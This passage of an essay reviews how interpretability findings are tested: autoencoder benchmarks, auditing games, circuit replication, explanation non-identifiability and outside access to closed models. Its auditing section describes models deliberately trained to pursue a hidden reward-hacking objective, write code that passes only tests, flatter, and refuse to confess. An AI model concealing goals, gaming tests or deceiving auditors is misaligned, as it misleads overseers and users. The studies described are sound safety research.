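Low scores are also hard to interpret. Every method that Mueller and colleagues tried on Gemma 2 scored between 29% and 33% on the carried 1, which they describe as chance. They suggest that the model may not have a variable for it. If someone had built that variable into the model, the low scores would clearly count against the methods.

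### Concepts in text

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 500 concepts taken from the labels of existing autoencoders for Gemma 2. For each concept, a language model wrote some passages that expressed it and some that didn't. In the detection test, each method had to tell the two apart. In the steering test, each method had to make Gemma work the concept into its replies, and another model rated the replies from 0 to 2 for fluency, relevance and use of the concept. The overall rating is the harmonic mean of these three scores, so it is 0 if any of them is 0.

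| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder latent, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder latent, chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

Counting words scored 0.914 without using Gemma, so a method can do well at detection without finding anything inside the model. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering, another case where a direction that is good for reading a concept is poor for changing behaviour. Asking the model in words gave the best steering by far, but it involves no claim about internal representations.

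The labels explain part of the autoencoders' poor showing, since choosing latents with labelled examples raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) improved steering in a similar way, by matching latents to the topic tags users gave to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. Their latents steered almost as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, but less well than prompting. Their procedure discards latents that seem unlikely to affect the output and keeps the 50 best matches, so the result shows that some latents steer well, but not that a dictionary has a good latent for every concept someone might need.

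### Models trained to hide something

In the most realistic tests, researchers plant a behaviour in a full-sized language model and ask investigators to find it. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to seek high scores from the reward models used in its training, including by exploiting their errors, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated without being told the objective. The three teams that found it had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth had neither and could only send the model prompts. The result shows that access to the weights and data can be enough to find a hidden objective, but it doesn't show how much the teams learned from the activations and how much from the data.

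Human teams can't play the same game again once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent as the investigator instead. The team planted 14 behaviours, such as constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Some models learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The team then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, which made 56 models in all. The agent could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the behaviour.

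With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0%. It has a second model write varied openings for the target to continue, and doesn't read activations. The five tools that read activations raised success on the easiest group of models from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but lowered it by about 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training against confessing. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any group. Steering the target towards honesty was the worst tool overall, with 22.3% success, because the target often produced confessions to faults it didn't have and the agent investigated them.

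In one case, though, an autoencoder clearly helped. The agent found a model's hidden opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, and in 8 of 16 when it could see autoencoder latents about regulation and criticism of governments. It succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with each of two tools that use only prompts.

In another case, the planted behaviour was to write code that works only on the test cases. The autoencoder showed latents about the input and output formats of programming problems, which was a good clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding. An audit can therefore fail because of the investigator, and even a successful audit isn't necessarily evidence about representations, since the agent can confirm a hunch just by talking to the model.

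### Is the planted case too easy?

Planted mechanisms may be unusually easy to find. Tracr's networks are far tidier than trained ones, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues showing that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's activations. A harmful tendency that developed gradually over ordinary training might be much more spread out. In Sheshadri and colleagues' own tests, success depended heavily on how the behavior was planted, averaging 51.3% across tools on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. Nobody knows which group is more like a model that came to hide something through ordinary training.

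Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that failing an easy case is informative. If autoencoders can't recover features that are straight directions by design, there is little reason to expect them to succeed on real models, where some features may not be straight directions. This is a good argument as long as the planted case is easier in the ways that matter, which it may not always be. Korznikov and colleagues packed 3,200 random directions into 100 dimensions, so the nearest neighbours overlap more than twice as much as in SynthSAEBench. A method that fails there might do better in a network whose directions overlap less. But overlap can't fully explain the failure, since TopK recovered almost everything from data with just as much overlap when the directions were equally common.

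More realistic tests don't fully solve the problem. Researchers can't be sure that a network trained in the normal way learned the mechanism they expected. They can force a network to learn that mechanism, but the result may not resemble anything normal training would produce.

Another approach is to judge tools by whether they help people do something useful, such as finding a fault. Casper and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans (hidden triggers that cause a wrong answer) in an image network and measured how well nine tools helped people identify the triggers in a multiple-choice test. Even the better tools had average success rates below 50%. This kind of test doesn't depend on any theory of what a feature is, and a planted trigger need not appear in any existing dataset, so people can't find it just by looking through the network's mistakes. But a tool can be useful without revealing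 what a network represents, as prompting was in AxBench, so the test suits someone who wants to fix a model better than someone who wants to know whether it represents French.

Researchers can also tune their methods to raise any of these scores, but a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a more accurate result. A circuit can imitate a model more closely without being closer to the model's own mechanism. MIB keeps part of its test data private, which stops entrants from tuning their methods to the exact answers but not from exploiting a weakness in the score itself. Someone who kept adjusting autoencoders to improve reconstruction could easily arrive at matching pursuit, and would need a test with planted features to discover that the improvement came from overlaps between features.

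## Would a second analyst reach the same conclusion?

An ordinary model has no design specifying what it represents, so one of the few ways to check a finding is to see whether a second analyst would reach the same conclusion. How much their agreement supports the finding depends on what the second analyst does differently.

### Four ways to repeat a study

Suppose a team reports that a certain circuit makes a language model answer French questions in French. Someone who doubts this could repeat the work in four ways.

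| What the second analyst does | What a different result would suggest | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns the original code on the same model | A mistake, or a step nobody wrote down | Usually low |
| Analyses the same model with other reasonable settings | The finding depends on choices the first team could have made differently | Grows with the number of settings |
| Studies the same model with a different method | One method is biased, or the two measure different things | Usually moderate |
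| Trains the network again from new random weights, then repeats the analysis | The finding is peculiar to one training run | A full training run |

Rerunning the code is a weak test because it reproduces any bias in the original numbers. Changing the settings or the method is a more demanding test, but anyone who has the weights can usually run it.

Retraining is easy for a toy network and feasible for a small language model. Training a frontier model costs so much that even its developer is unlikely to repeat it just to see whether a circuit reappears. The result of another training run matters for a claim that language models in general contain a certain circuit, but not for a claim that one particular chatbot is lying.

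### What carries over between training runs

Trott (2025) argues in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that most interpretability researchers want general claims but have no agreed account of which findings should carry over from one model to another. It isn't obvious what would count as finding the same circuit in two models. Researchers identify an attention head by its layer and number, but the numbering within a layer is arbitrary, so two networks could have the same head under different numbers.

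Trott suggests five ways components of different networks might correspond. They might perform the same function, sit at a similar depth, develop at the same stage of training, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy a similar region in the space of possible weights.

To test two of these, depth and timing, Trott chose a very simple component, a head that attends to the token just before the current one. Its score on a sentence of *n* tokens is

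*R = (1 / (n − 1)) × Σ A(i, i − 1)*

where *A(i, i − 1)* is the share of its attention that token *i* gives to the previous token, and the sum runs from the second token to the last. If the last four tokens of a five-token sentence give shares of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8, the head scores 0.8.

The study covered four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million weights, each trained nine times with different random seeds. At every size, strong previous-token heads tended to appear after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to every run explained 95% of the variation in the strongest head's score. The heads' location was much less consistent. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and in layer 4 in others.

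Trott also found that the heads appeared slightly earlier in larger models and reached higher scores. The higher scores may be partly because larger models have more heads, which makes a high maximum more likely. The curves for different-sized models rose at about the same time, which is more informative than their average correlation of 0.95, because curves that all start low and rise would correlate fairly well anyway.

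The study measured where the heads attend and not whether the model uses what they collect, so it doesn't show that the heads do the same job in every run. Trott picked an easy case deliberately, reasoning that if nothing carried over here, there would be little hope for complicated circuits. Few other models allow such a study, because most developers don't release extra training runs or checkpoints saved during training. (Retraining a sparse autoencoder with a new seed is a different test, since it changes the tool and leaves the network alone.)

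### One model, one task and 15,840 analyses

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested what happens when analysts study the same model with different settings. The EU's AI Act motivated the study. It requires providers of high-risk systems to file technical documentation that covers the system's general logic, and a circuit is an obvious thing to include. Mahale assumes that an audit is worth having only if two auditors would reach the same conclusion.

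The model was GPT-2 Small, which has 32,491 connections by Mahale's count, and the task was to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John. To find a circuit, an analyst has to choose:

- a procedure for scoring the connections
- what to put in place of the signals that are removed
- how to corrupt the prompts
- a metric for judging the circuit
- a threshold, which determines how large the circuit is
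- a wording for the prompts
- a random sample of prompts.

Mahale took every option from published software and planned 18,480 combinations. The plan was public before the main run began, and Mahale had already drafted two abstracts, one for each possible outcome.

One of the seven scoring procedures crashed every time, even though the task was the software library's own standard one. That left 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 each produced a circuit and 8,279 produced none that met the threshold. One metric failed to yield a circuit in only 0.3% of its analyses and so accounted for about half of all the circuits found, while another failed in 78%.

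A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement, such as "early layers, distributed". The statement says which part of the network dominates the circuit and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed. The flip rate is the chance that two analyses give different statements:

*F = 1 − Σ n꜀(n꜀ − 1) / (N(N − 1))*

Here *N* is the number of analyses and *n꜀* is the number that resulted in statement *c*. If five of ten analysts choose one statement, three choose another and two choose a third, *F* = 1 − (20 + 6 + 2)/90, or about 0.69. About 69% of pairs of analysts disagree, even though half the analysts chose the same statement.

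In Mahale's study, the flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement was "early layers, distributed", in 41.1% of the analyses, followed by "late layers, sparse", in 28.5%. The median overlap between circuits, measured as the connections two circuits share divided by all the connections in either, was only 4%. At that level, two circuits of 200 connections each would share about 15.

No single setting accounted for all the flips. Fixing the metric lowered the flip rate the most, but only to 59.4%. Fixing the random sample of prompts left it at 73.1%.

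### How much of the disagreement comes from size

Mahale warns that differences in circuit size distort these figures. The circuits had between 10 and 10,000 connections, and about 18% of the pairs compared one of the smallest with one of the largest. Such a pair can't overlap by more than 0.1%, even if the large circuit contains all of the small one.

When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the flip rate fell to 27.5%. Random circuits of the same sizes had a flip rate of 42.3%, so the discovered ones do carry information. The results for particular sizes are less tidy:

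| Connections in the circuit | Number of analyses | Flip rate, discovered circuits | Flip rate, random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

A random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every attention head and MLP in the model, so it always yields the same statement. The discovered circuits also agreed perfectly at 5,000 connections and above, but this isn't evidence for the method, since random circuits of that size do too. At the smaller sizes, the flip rate for discovered circuits was between 34% and 58%. The overall flip rate of 27.5% is low partly because many of the circuits were very large.

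The smallest circuits, which had 10 connections, also performed little better than chance, choosing the right one of two names on about 51% of the prompts. A third of all the analyses produced circuits of this size. A competent analyst would probably not report one, but excluding them wouldn't remove the disagreement, which was about as common among circuits with 500 to 2,000 connections.

The circuits looked different, and they weren't interchangeable either. Mahale compared which prompts each circuit got right. On average, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts. That is hardly better than chance, since two circuits that were each right on a random 70% of prompts would agree on 58% of them (0.7² + 0.3²). Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015.

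These results come from one small model, one task and one software library. Mahale published a plan for repeating the study on Pythia 160M before running any of it, and has designed a version with a second task. Agreement might be higher or lower with larger models.

### When would a circuit be fit to file?

Mahale proposes a rule that a regulator could apply. The provider lists the settings that a competent analyst could defend, with a source for each, and publishes the program that turns circuits into statements. The provider then runs all the combinations and finds the share that gave the most common statement. The evidence is fit to file if

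*π\* ≥ 1 − α*

where *π\** is that share and *α* is the disagreement the regulator will tolerate. At the loosest tolerance in the study, 20%, the share has to reach 80%. GPT-2 Small's circuits managed 41.1%. Even the simplest kind of statement, with only two possible versions, reached only 72.9%.

The rule is practical because the regulator doesn't have to decide which settings are correct. But it measures agreement, which can be worthless. Random circuits with 1,000 or more connections would pass with a perfect score. A provider could also pass by making the statement vague enough to fit every circuit, or by leaving out inconvenient settings. Requiring a published program and a list of settings makes those tricks easier to spot. The rule would also need a comparison with a null model to stop random circuits from passing. Mahale made that comparison in the study but did not include it in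 the rule.

### How two explanations can tie

Why would careful analysts find different circuits in the same network? One proposed cause is non-identifiability, which means that the evidence doesn't single out one explanation. More data of the same kind won't help in that case. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* puts the idea in a formula:

*L(e) = E[D(q(C), S_e(q))]*

- *e* is a candidate explanation, such as a circuit.
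- *C* is the network, together with the kind of input under study.
- *q* is a question about *C*, such as "What would the output be if we set this neuron to 1?", and *q(C)* is the correct answer.
- *S_e(q)* is the answer that the explanation gives.
- *D* measures how far apart the two answers are.
- *E* takes the average over the questions the researcher has chosen, with more weight on some than on others if need be.

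*L(e)* is therefore the explanation's average error. The problem is identifiable if exactly one candidate has the lowest error. Candidates count as the same if they differ only in ways the researcher has decided don't matter.

We can adapt a small example from the paper, using French text. Two neurons, A and B, each have the value 1 if a text is in French and 0 if not. The network replies in French if either neuron is 1. A circuit keeps some of these neurons and sets the others to 0. Suppose half the texts are in French, and let *D* be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

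On ordinary texts, a circuit with A alone always predicts the network's output correctly, and so does a circuit with B alone. Now suppose the researcher leaves the network unchanged half the time, sets A to 1 a quarter of the time, and sets B to 1 a quarter of the time. When B is set to 1, the network always replies in French. The circuit with A alone has no B to set, so it gets the English texts wrong. Its average error is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125.

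| Neurons in the circuit | Error on ordinary texts | Error with the interventions included |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| A | 0 | 0.125 |
| B | 0 | 0.125 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |

Without the intervention results, three explanations fit the evidence equally well. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't help, because A and B are the same size and both are smaller than the third, which is the only circuit that also predicts the intervention results.

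*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two sources of ties. Overdetermination means that the network really has several pathways that are each enough to produce the behaviour, as in this example. The remedy is to ask more searching questions, usually by intervening. Underspecification means that the evidence is too thin to choose between explanations. If every French text in the data is a recipe, for instance, a probe could be detecting either French or recipes. The paper recommends restricting which explanations researchers consider, for instance by limiting the power of the probe, but this won't always break the tie, because even a linear probe could learn either property.

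Adding questions can reduce the number of candidates that answer every question correctly, but never increase it. We know which interventions to add in the example, but in a large network, one pathway may take over from another only in certain contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions would reveal that.

Ties of this kind can't fully explain Mahale's result. Tied explanations answer the same questions equally well, but Mahale's circuits ranged from barely better than guessing to about 95% correct. Analysts who chose different metrics or replaced the removed signals differently were in effect asking different questions, which probably explains some of the disagreement. Some probably also comes from procedures that failed to find a good circuit.

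### Finding every circuit in a toy network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated how common exact ties are, using networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. One network had two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each, and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the two inputs is 1.

They first tested every possible circuit on its own, with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logical operation, such as "and" or "or", that were consistent with the activations. They found an average of about 536 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

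Starting from an algorithm didn't produce a unique answer either. There are many ways to compute XOR. One algorithm checks that at least one input is 1 but not both, and another checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to match them to parts of the network with perfect interchange accuracy. Both algorithms had such matches, so the test couldn't show which one the network used.

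The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Every network in which any circuit interpretation was found had more than one. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of interpretations, at least up to four operations, perhaps because the network then had less spare capacity.

Some of these explanations may differ only trivially, for instance by one superfluous connection. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so an explanation has few cases to match. A language model handles vastly more inputs and tasks, which could rule out many candidates. Méloux and colleagues accept that larger models might behave differently but think someone would have to show that they do. They did find 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros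 from ones.

### Would success without truth be a miracle?

Ties also occur in published research. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two teams who studied the same algorithmic task and published explanations of what appeared to be the same model. Both explanations looked valid, but their proposed mechanisms were inconsistent. This could mean that at least one team was wrong, or that there is no fact about which mechanism the network uses.

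In their companion paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend a realist answer. They think a trained network that generalises well contains one true explanation of its behaviour, in terms of the structures it has learned, and that interpretability researchers are trying to find it. They adapt an argument associated with the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Satellite navigation relies on relativity, and if the theory were far from the truth, its accurate predictions would be a miracle. So the theory is probably close to the truth, and the things it describes probably exist.

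Ayonrinde and Jaburi use this argument twice. First, a good network makes accurate predictions about new data, which would be a miracle if its internal states didn't correspond, at least roughly, to things in the world. Second, if a researcher's explanation predicts the activations at every layer and the effects of editing them, it would be a miracle for that explanation to be nothing like the true one.

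The argument from an explanation's success to its truth is reasonable when its rivals fail. But if several incompatible explanations succeed, at most one can be true, so a false explanation can evidently succeed without a miracle. Such success is even less surprising if researchers tried thousands of candidates first. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also conclude that the true explanation is unique, but the argument shows at most that a successful explanation is probably near *a* truth about the network.

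A realist can reply that many ties come from lax standards. In the French example, the circuit with A alone gives the right output for every text, but it treats B as always 0, even though B is 1 whenever the text is French. Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask that an explanation match the network's activations at each layer, not just its outputs. Only the circuit with both neurons does that, so their standard breaks the tie without any intervention.

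An explanation can match every activation and still not be useful. The complete record of a network's arithmetic on a given input, for example, is trivially correct, and nobody disputes it. Researchers disagree about short descriptions in terms of concepts, where two candidates such as "French" and "French words" may match the activations about equally well.

### Choosing by explanatory virtues

Scientists often face several theories that fit the data, and they don't treat them all as equally good. Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect the qualities that philosophers have recommended for choosing between theories, and argue that these qualities are signs of truth and not just matters of taste. They give most weight to simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary. Fruitfulness means success on data that nobody had when the explanation was proposed.

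An explanation is hard to vary if people can't easily adjust it to fit whatever turns up. Ayonrinde and Jaburi express this with a score,

*log(accuracy) − complexity*

where accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the observed data. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change would raise its score.

Suppose the claim "this direction represents French" has a log accuracy of −20 bits and takes 10 bits to write down, so its score is −30. Someone notices an English menu with a high reading and adds "or English menus with French dish names". The longer claim takes 16 bits and raises the log accuracy only to −18, so its score is −34 and the addition isn't worth making. If there were many such menus, the original claim might have a log accuracy of −40 and the longer one −28. Their scores would be −50 and −44, so the original would no longer be hard to vary.

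The method depends on how people measure complexity, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that different measures can rank explanations differently. It is also unclear why a network should have learned the mechanism that people find simplest. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the sharper objection that A and B are interchangeable in the network with two neurons, so no criterion that treats them alike can prefer one to the other.

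The best defence of relying on explanatory virtues is that they are meant to be used together. A circuit with one neuron is simpler, but the circuit with both neurons is more fruitful once someone tries an intervention. This is a good defence, although the choice between the circuits then depends mostly on the new experiment. The virtues seem most useful for deciding which explanation to test next, and for rejecting explanations that have survived only because somebody keeps patching them.

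### Is there a list of features to find?

Much of the search for features assumes that there is a definite set of them to discover. Smith (2024), who has worked on sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind, questions this assumption in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. Smith accepts that networks represent many things as directions, but the strong feature hypothesis holds that everything a network computes consists of operations on such directions, each with a meaning that people can understand on its own. If so, a big enough catalogue of features would completely describe the network.

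Smith doubts that the world divides neatly into simple concepts. "Dog" could be one feature, or each breed could have its own. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes using six directions, one for each colour and shape. A large enough autoencoder might instead learn nine, one for each combination, such as "red circle". Both sets of directions could describe the activations accurately.

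Some parts of a computation may not mean anything outside it. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, but the counter doesn't stand for anything in the program's input or output, so someone who only looked at which inputs made it high or low would struggle to label it. Smith holds that the meaning of an internal state is its use in the network. When Smith studied how small Pythia models handle relative clauses, several latents seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural, but they looked more specialised judging by the texts that activated them most strongly.

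A network may also have knowledge that it doesn't represent explicitly, an idea Smith takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A chess program might look up a rule about how knights move, or it might have many small mechanisms that together make it move knights correctly, with no single state that stands for the rule. Any system must at some point act without consulting another representation, or the process would never end. Two analysts looking for a "knight rule" in a network of the second kind could identify different directions, neither of which would represent the rule.

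A reader commented on Smith's post that existing techniques can't distinguish a network that violates the strong hypothesis from one that fits it but uses features no human would understand. Smith answered that a structure would count against the hypothesis if it clearly did something useful but didn't reduce to separate directions. Others had already found representations that need more than one dimension. The hypothesis is therefore testable, provided its defenders don't keep widening the definition of a feature.

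There is also contrary evidence. Othello-GPT has an explicit record of the board, and Cammarata's audits suggest that most neurons in a large model have one main function. If that holds up, clear meanings are more common than Smith expected, at least on ordinary text. But a list of those meanings still might not explain everything the network does. In a later review of the post, Smith said that its title should have been firmer, and that sparse autoencoders are useful for approximate, exploratory work but not for finding a model's true variables.

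### Explanations for a purpose

Pragmatists think it is a mistake to search for the one true explanation. For them, an explanation is a simplified model for predicting or controlling something, and it is good if it does that job. Méloux and colleagues point to a similar case in physics. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but give identical predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient.

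*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a pragmatist view, in which a researcher chooses the questions, the kinds of explanation to consider and the measure of error. Once those choices are fixed, which explanation has the lowest error depends on the network, not on anyone's preferences. A researcher could still choose the questions to favour a particular explanation. Reporting the choices, as the paper recommends, doesn't prevent this but helps readers notice it.

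Realists have a stronger objection, which is that people often want an explanation of a network because they worry about situations nobody has tested. The circuits with A alone and B alone are equally useful for ordinary French and English texts, but their predictions differ if later training damages neuron A. Someone who knew the real mechanism would know that the network would still reply in French. A pragmatist can reply that the researcher should have included damage to A among the questions, but nobody can list every future situation.

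Realists and pragmatists are closer in practice than this suggests. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are realists, but they accept that the best explanation depends partly on what people want to do with it, because someone who needs a guarantee about a model's behaviour needs more precision than someone who only wants to steer the model. A realist also needs evidence that rules out rival explanations before saying which mechanism is real, and a pragmatist would run largely the same experiments to find out where the explanation stops working.

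When those experiments haven't been done, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting every explanation tied for the best fit to the evidence instead of picking one. For the small French network, a researcher who had tested only ordinary texts would report that A alone, B alone or both together could explain the replies. Setting each neuron to 1 in turn would show which of these explanations is correct.

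## Can outsiders inspect and repeat the evidence?

Setting neuron A to 1 takes a few seconds but requires access to the network. Some of the best-known findings about representations concern commercial models whose weights only the developer holds. Other researchers can read how the developer made the measurements but can't repeat them. If Leonelli is right that data must be something researchers can circulate, it is doubtful that the activations behind these findings count as data for anyone outside the company.

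### What a reader needs

Suppose a company says it has found the French direction in its chatbot and publishes it as (0.6, 0, 0.8). Without the chatbot's activations, outsiders can't check whether French A gives a reading of 1.6 or whether an English menu gives the same reading. The table lists what a reader would need and what researchers commonly release, though every row has exceptions.

| Material | What a reader can check with it | Studies of open models | Developers' reports on closed models |
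|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | New texts, controls and edits | Public | Withheld |
| Activations | The original numbers | Rarely stored, but easy to recompute | A few examples |
| Probe or dictionary | Which direction the claim is about | Often public for autoencoders, less often for probes | Usually withheld, though readers can sometimes browse some latents |
| Prompts | Whether the texts share some other property | Usually public | Often only a selection |
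| Code | Mistakes and unstated steps | Often public | Sometimes, in a version for open models |
| Record of analysis choices | How many other analyses failed | Rarely public | Rarely public |

Anyone with the weights and the prompts can recompute the activations, which helps because saved activations take up a lot of space. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and a residual stream of 2,304 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, saving the stream after every layer takes about 120 kilobytes per token, or 120 gigabytes for a million tokens.

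Outsiders need a record of what the analysts did, even if they have the model's weights. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, want interpretability methods to find the same mechanism consistently across runs and despite small changes. They describe a refusal feature that researchers had identified from chat-formatted text, but which didn't carry over when the model processed web text. Someone who had only the feature's direction, and no note about the kind of text used to find it, might test it on web pages and decide that the original researchers had made a mistake.

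### Open models and shared tools

In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a public collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models. To train them, the team saved about 20 pebibytes of activations (more than 20 million gigabytes), far more than most university groups could store. In December 2025 the company added Gemma Scope 2, which covers Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion weights.

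Studies that use the same collection of autoencoders also share its quirks. Paulo and Belrose found that the autoencoders in Gemma Scope have the same random seed, so two studies that use it are less independent than they look. But outsiders could investigate the seed's effect only because the autoencoders were public.

Neuronpedia is a website where anyone can look up latents from Gemma Scope and other collections, see which texts activate them, and try out new texts. Visitors can quickly check a label this way, but trying the few texts they happen to think of does not replace a controlled test.

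The National Deep Inference Fabric, which has funding from the US National Science Foundation, runs large open models on shared computers. Researchers write an experiment on their own machines with a library called NNsight and submit it to the service, which runs it inside the model and returns the activations or outputs they asked for. This lets people patch activations in a model with hundreds of billions of weights even if they can't afford the hardware to run it. The service can't host every model forever, so the weights also need to be public elsewhere if people are to repeat an experiment years later.

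The recent argument about neurons shows how open models let outsiders check claims. Goodfire made claims about Qwen models that anyone can download, and the critic inneratom-ai soon applied Goodfire's own limit to other open models. If Goodfire had studied only a closed model, critics could have questioned its reasoning but not measured the same network themselves.

### Results that only the developer could measure

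Shi and colleagues survey research reports from companies and other institutions alongside journal papers and preprints, and they name a report in the text when they rely on it. This is sensible because a reader may want to treat a company's report on its own closed model differently from a result that others can rerun. Researchers have tried to repeat several results from closed models on open ones.

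Anthropic trained an autoencoder with 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. For about a day in May 2024, the company let the public talk to a version of the model with a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge amplified, and the model brought up the bridge in almost any conversation. People could see that the edit worked, but they could not tell whether editing a different direction would have worked as well. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* reproduced the basic extraction and steering of latents on Llama 3.1, but the steering was fragile and depended on the layer, the strength of the edit and the context.

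In Anthropic's 2025 study of circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model seemed to reach "Texas" as an internal step before answering "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers in an Anthropic fellowship programme later worked with the group behind Neuronpedia to release a version of the method for open models, and found a similar "Texas" step in Gemma 2 2B. This is encouraging, though some of the people involved had links to Anthropic. To their credit, the researchers on the Claude study reported that the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they had tried, but outsiders can't examine the other three quarters to see what went wrong.

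The third is about whether a model can notice changes to its own activations. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added the direction for a concept to the activations of Claude models and asked the models whether they detected an injected thought. The best model noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time. Hahami and colleagues (2025) ran the same procedure on Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller model, and also got 20%. But the ability largely disappeared when they asked the question differently, for instance by having Llama pick the concept from a list. Only Anthropic has the access to Claude's activations needed to test whether Claude fails in the same way.

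None of these replications could settle the original claim, which was about Claude. A successful one may also be less reassuring than it seems, because using the same method can reproduce the same error. Suppose that a real finding about Claude has a 60% chance of reappearing in a small open model, and that an artefact of the method has a 50% chance. Someone who was 50% confident that the finding was real should then move only to about 55% after a success (0.6/1.1) or 44% after a failure (0.4/0.9).

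A failure to replicate the result in a smaller model is also hard to interpret because that model may lack the ability being studied. The failure would be stronger evidence against the original result if there were good reason to expect the two models to be alike in that respect. By contrast, each open model provides a direct test of a claim about how *most* language models work.

I think open models are more useful for testing a method than a finding. Researchers can randomise an open model's weights, plant a known feature or change the prompts, and measure how often the method detects something that isn't there. False positives on Llama are a good reason to distrust the method's results on Claude until Anthropic has run the same controls.

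### When the model is withdrawn

Anthropic retired Claude 3 Sonnet in July 2025, about fourteen months after reporting on its latents. Outsiders could never read the model's activations, but until it was retired they could compare its behaviour with what the latents were supposed to explain. In November 2025 the company promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as it exists. The evidence therefore still exists, but outsiders would need Anthropic's help to examine it.

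People can keep copies of open models. BERT dates from 2018, and Méloux and colleagues could still run random-weights tests on it in 2025.

### What outside evaluators may see and publish

In autumn 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents acted outside their instructions, Anthropic and OpenAI began bringing outside evaluators into their offices. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators need this access because some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release.

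Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, had begun receiving "employee-like access". Six METR employees have company laptops and desks, and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in certain categories. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic decides what belongs in those categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

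Сизов (2026), in the Ukrainian report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, gives customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architectures as examples of these categories under the arrangement. Architecture could be a problem for claims about representations, because it is hard to say which layer a probe reads, or how many attention heads a circuit contains, without revealing something about how the model is built.

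Neither news report mentions activations. Anthropic's own staff use them as evidence, for instance in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, so METR's tools may well include a way to read them. But permission to read activations wouldn't by itself allow METR to publish them.

METR's first results since the announcement were about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, not about representations, but they show how redaction can work in practice. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a broader right than it had described in October. METR could give its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss,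 and explained that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR publicly disagreed with the company. METR accepted that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It is a good sign that an evaluator with this much access can dissent. But readers who want to know which group is right have to decide which to trust, because both have seen evidence that readers haven't.

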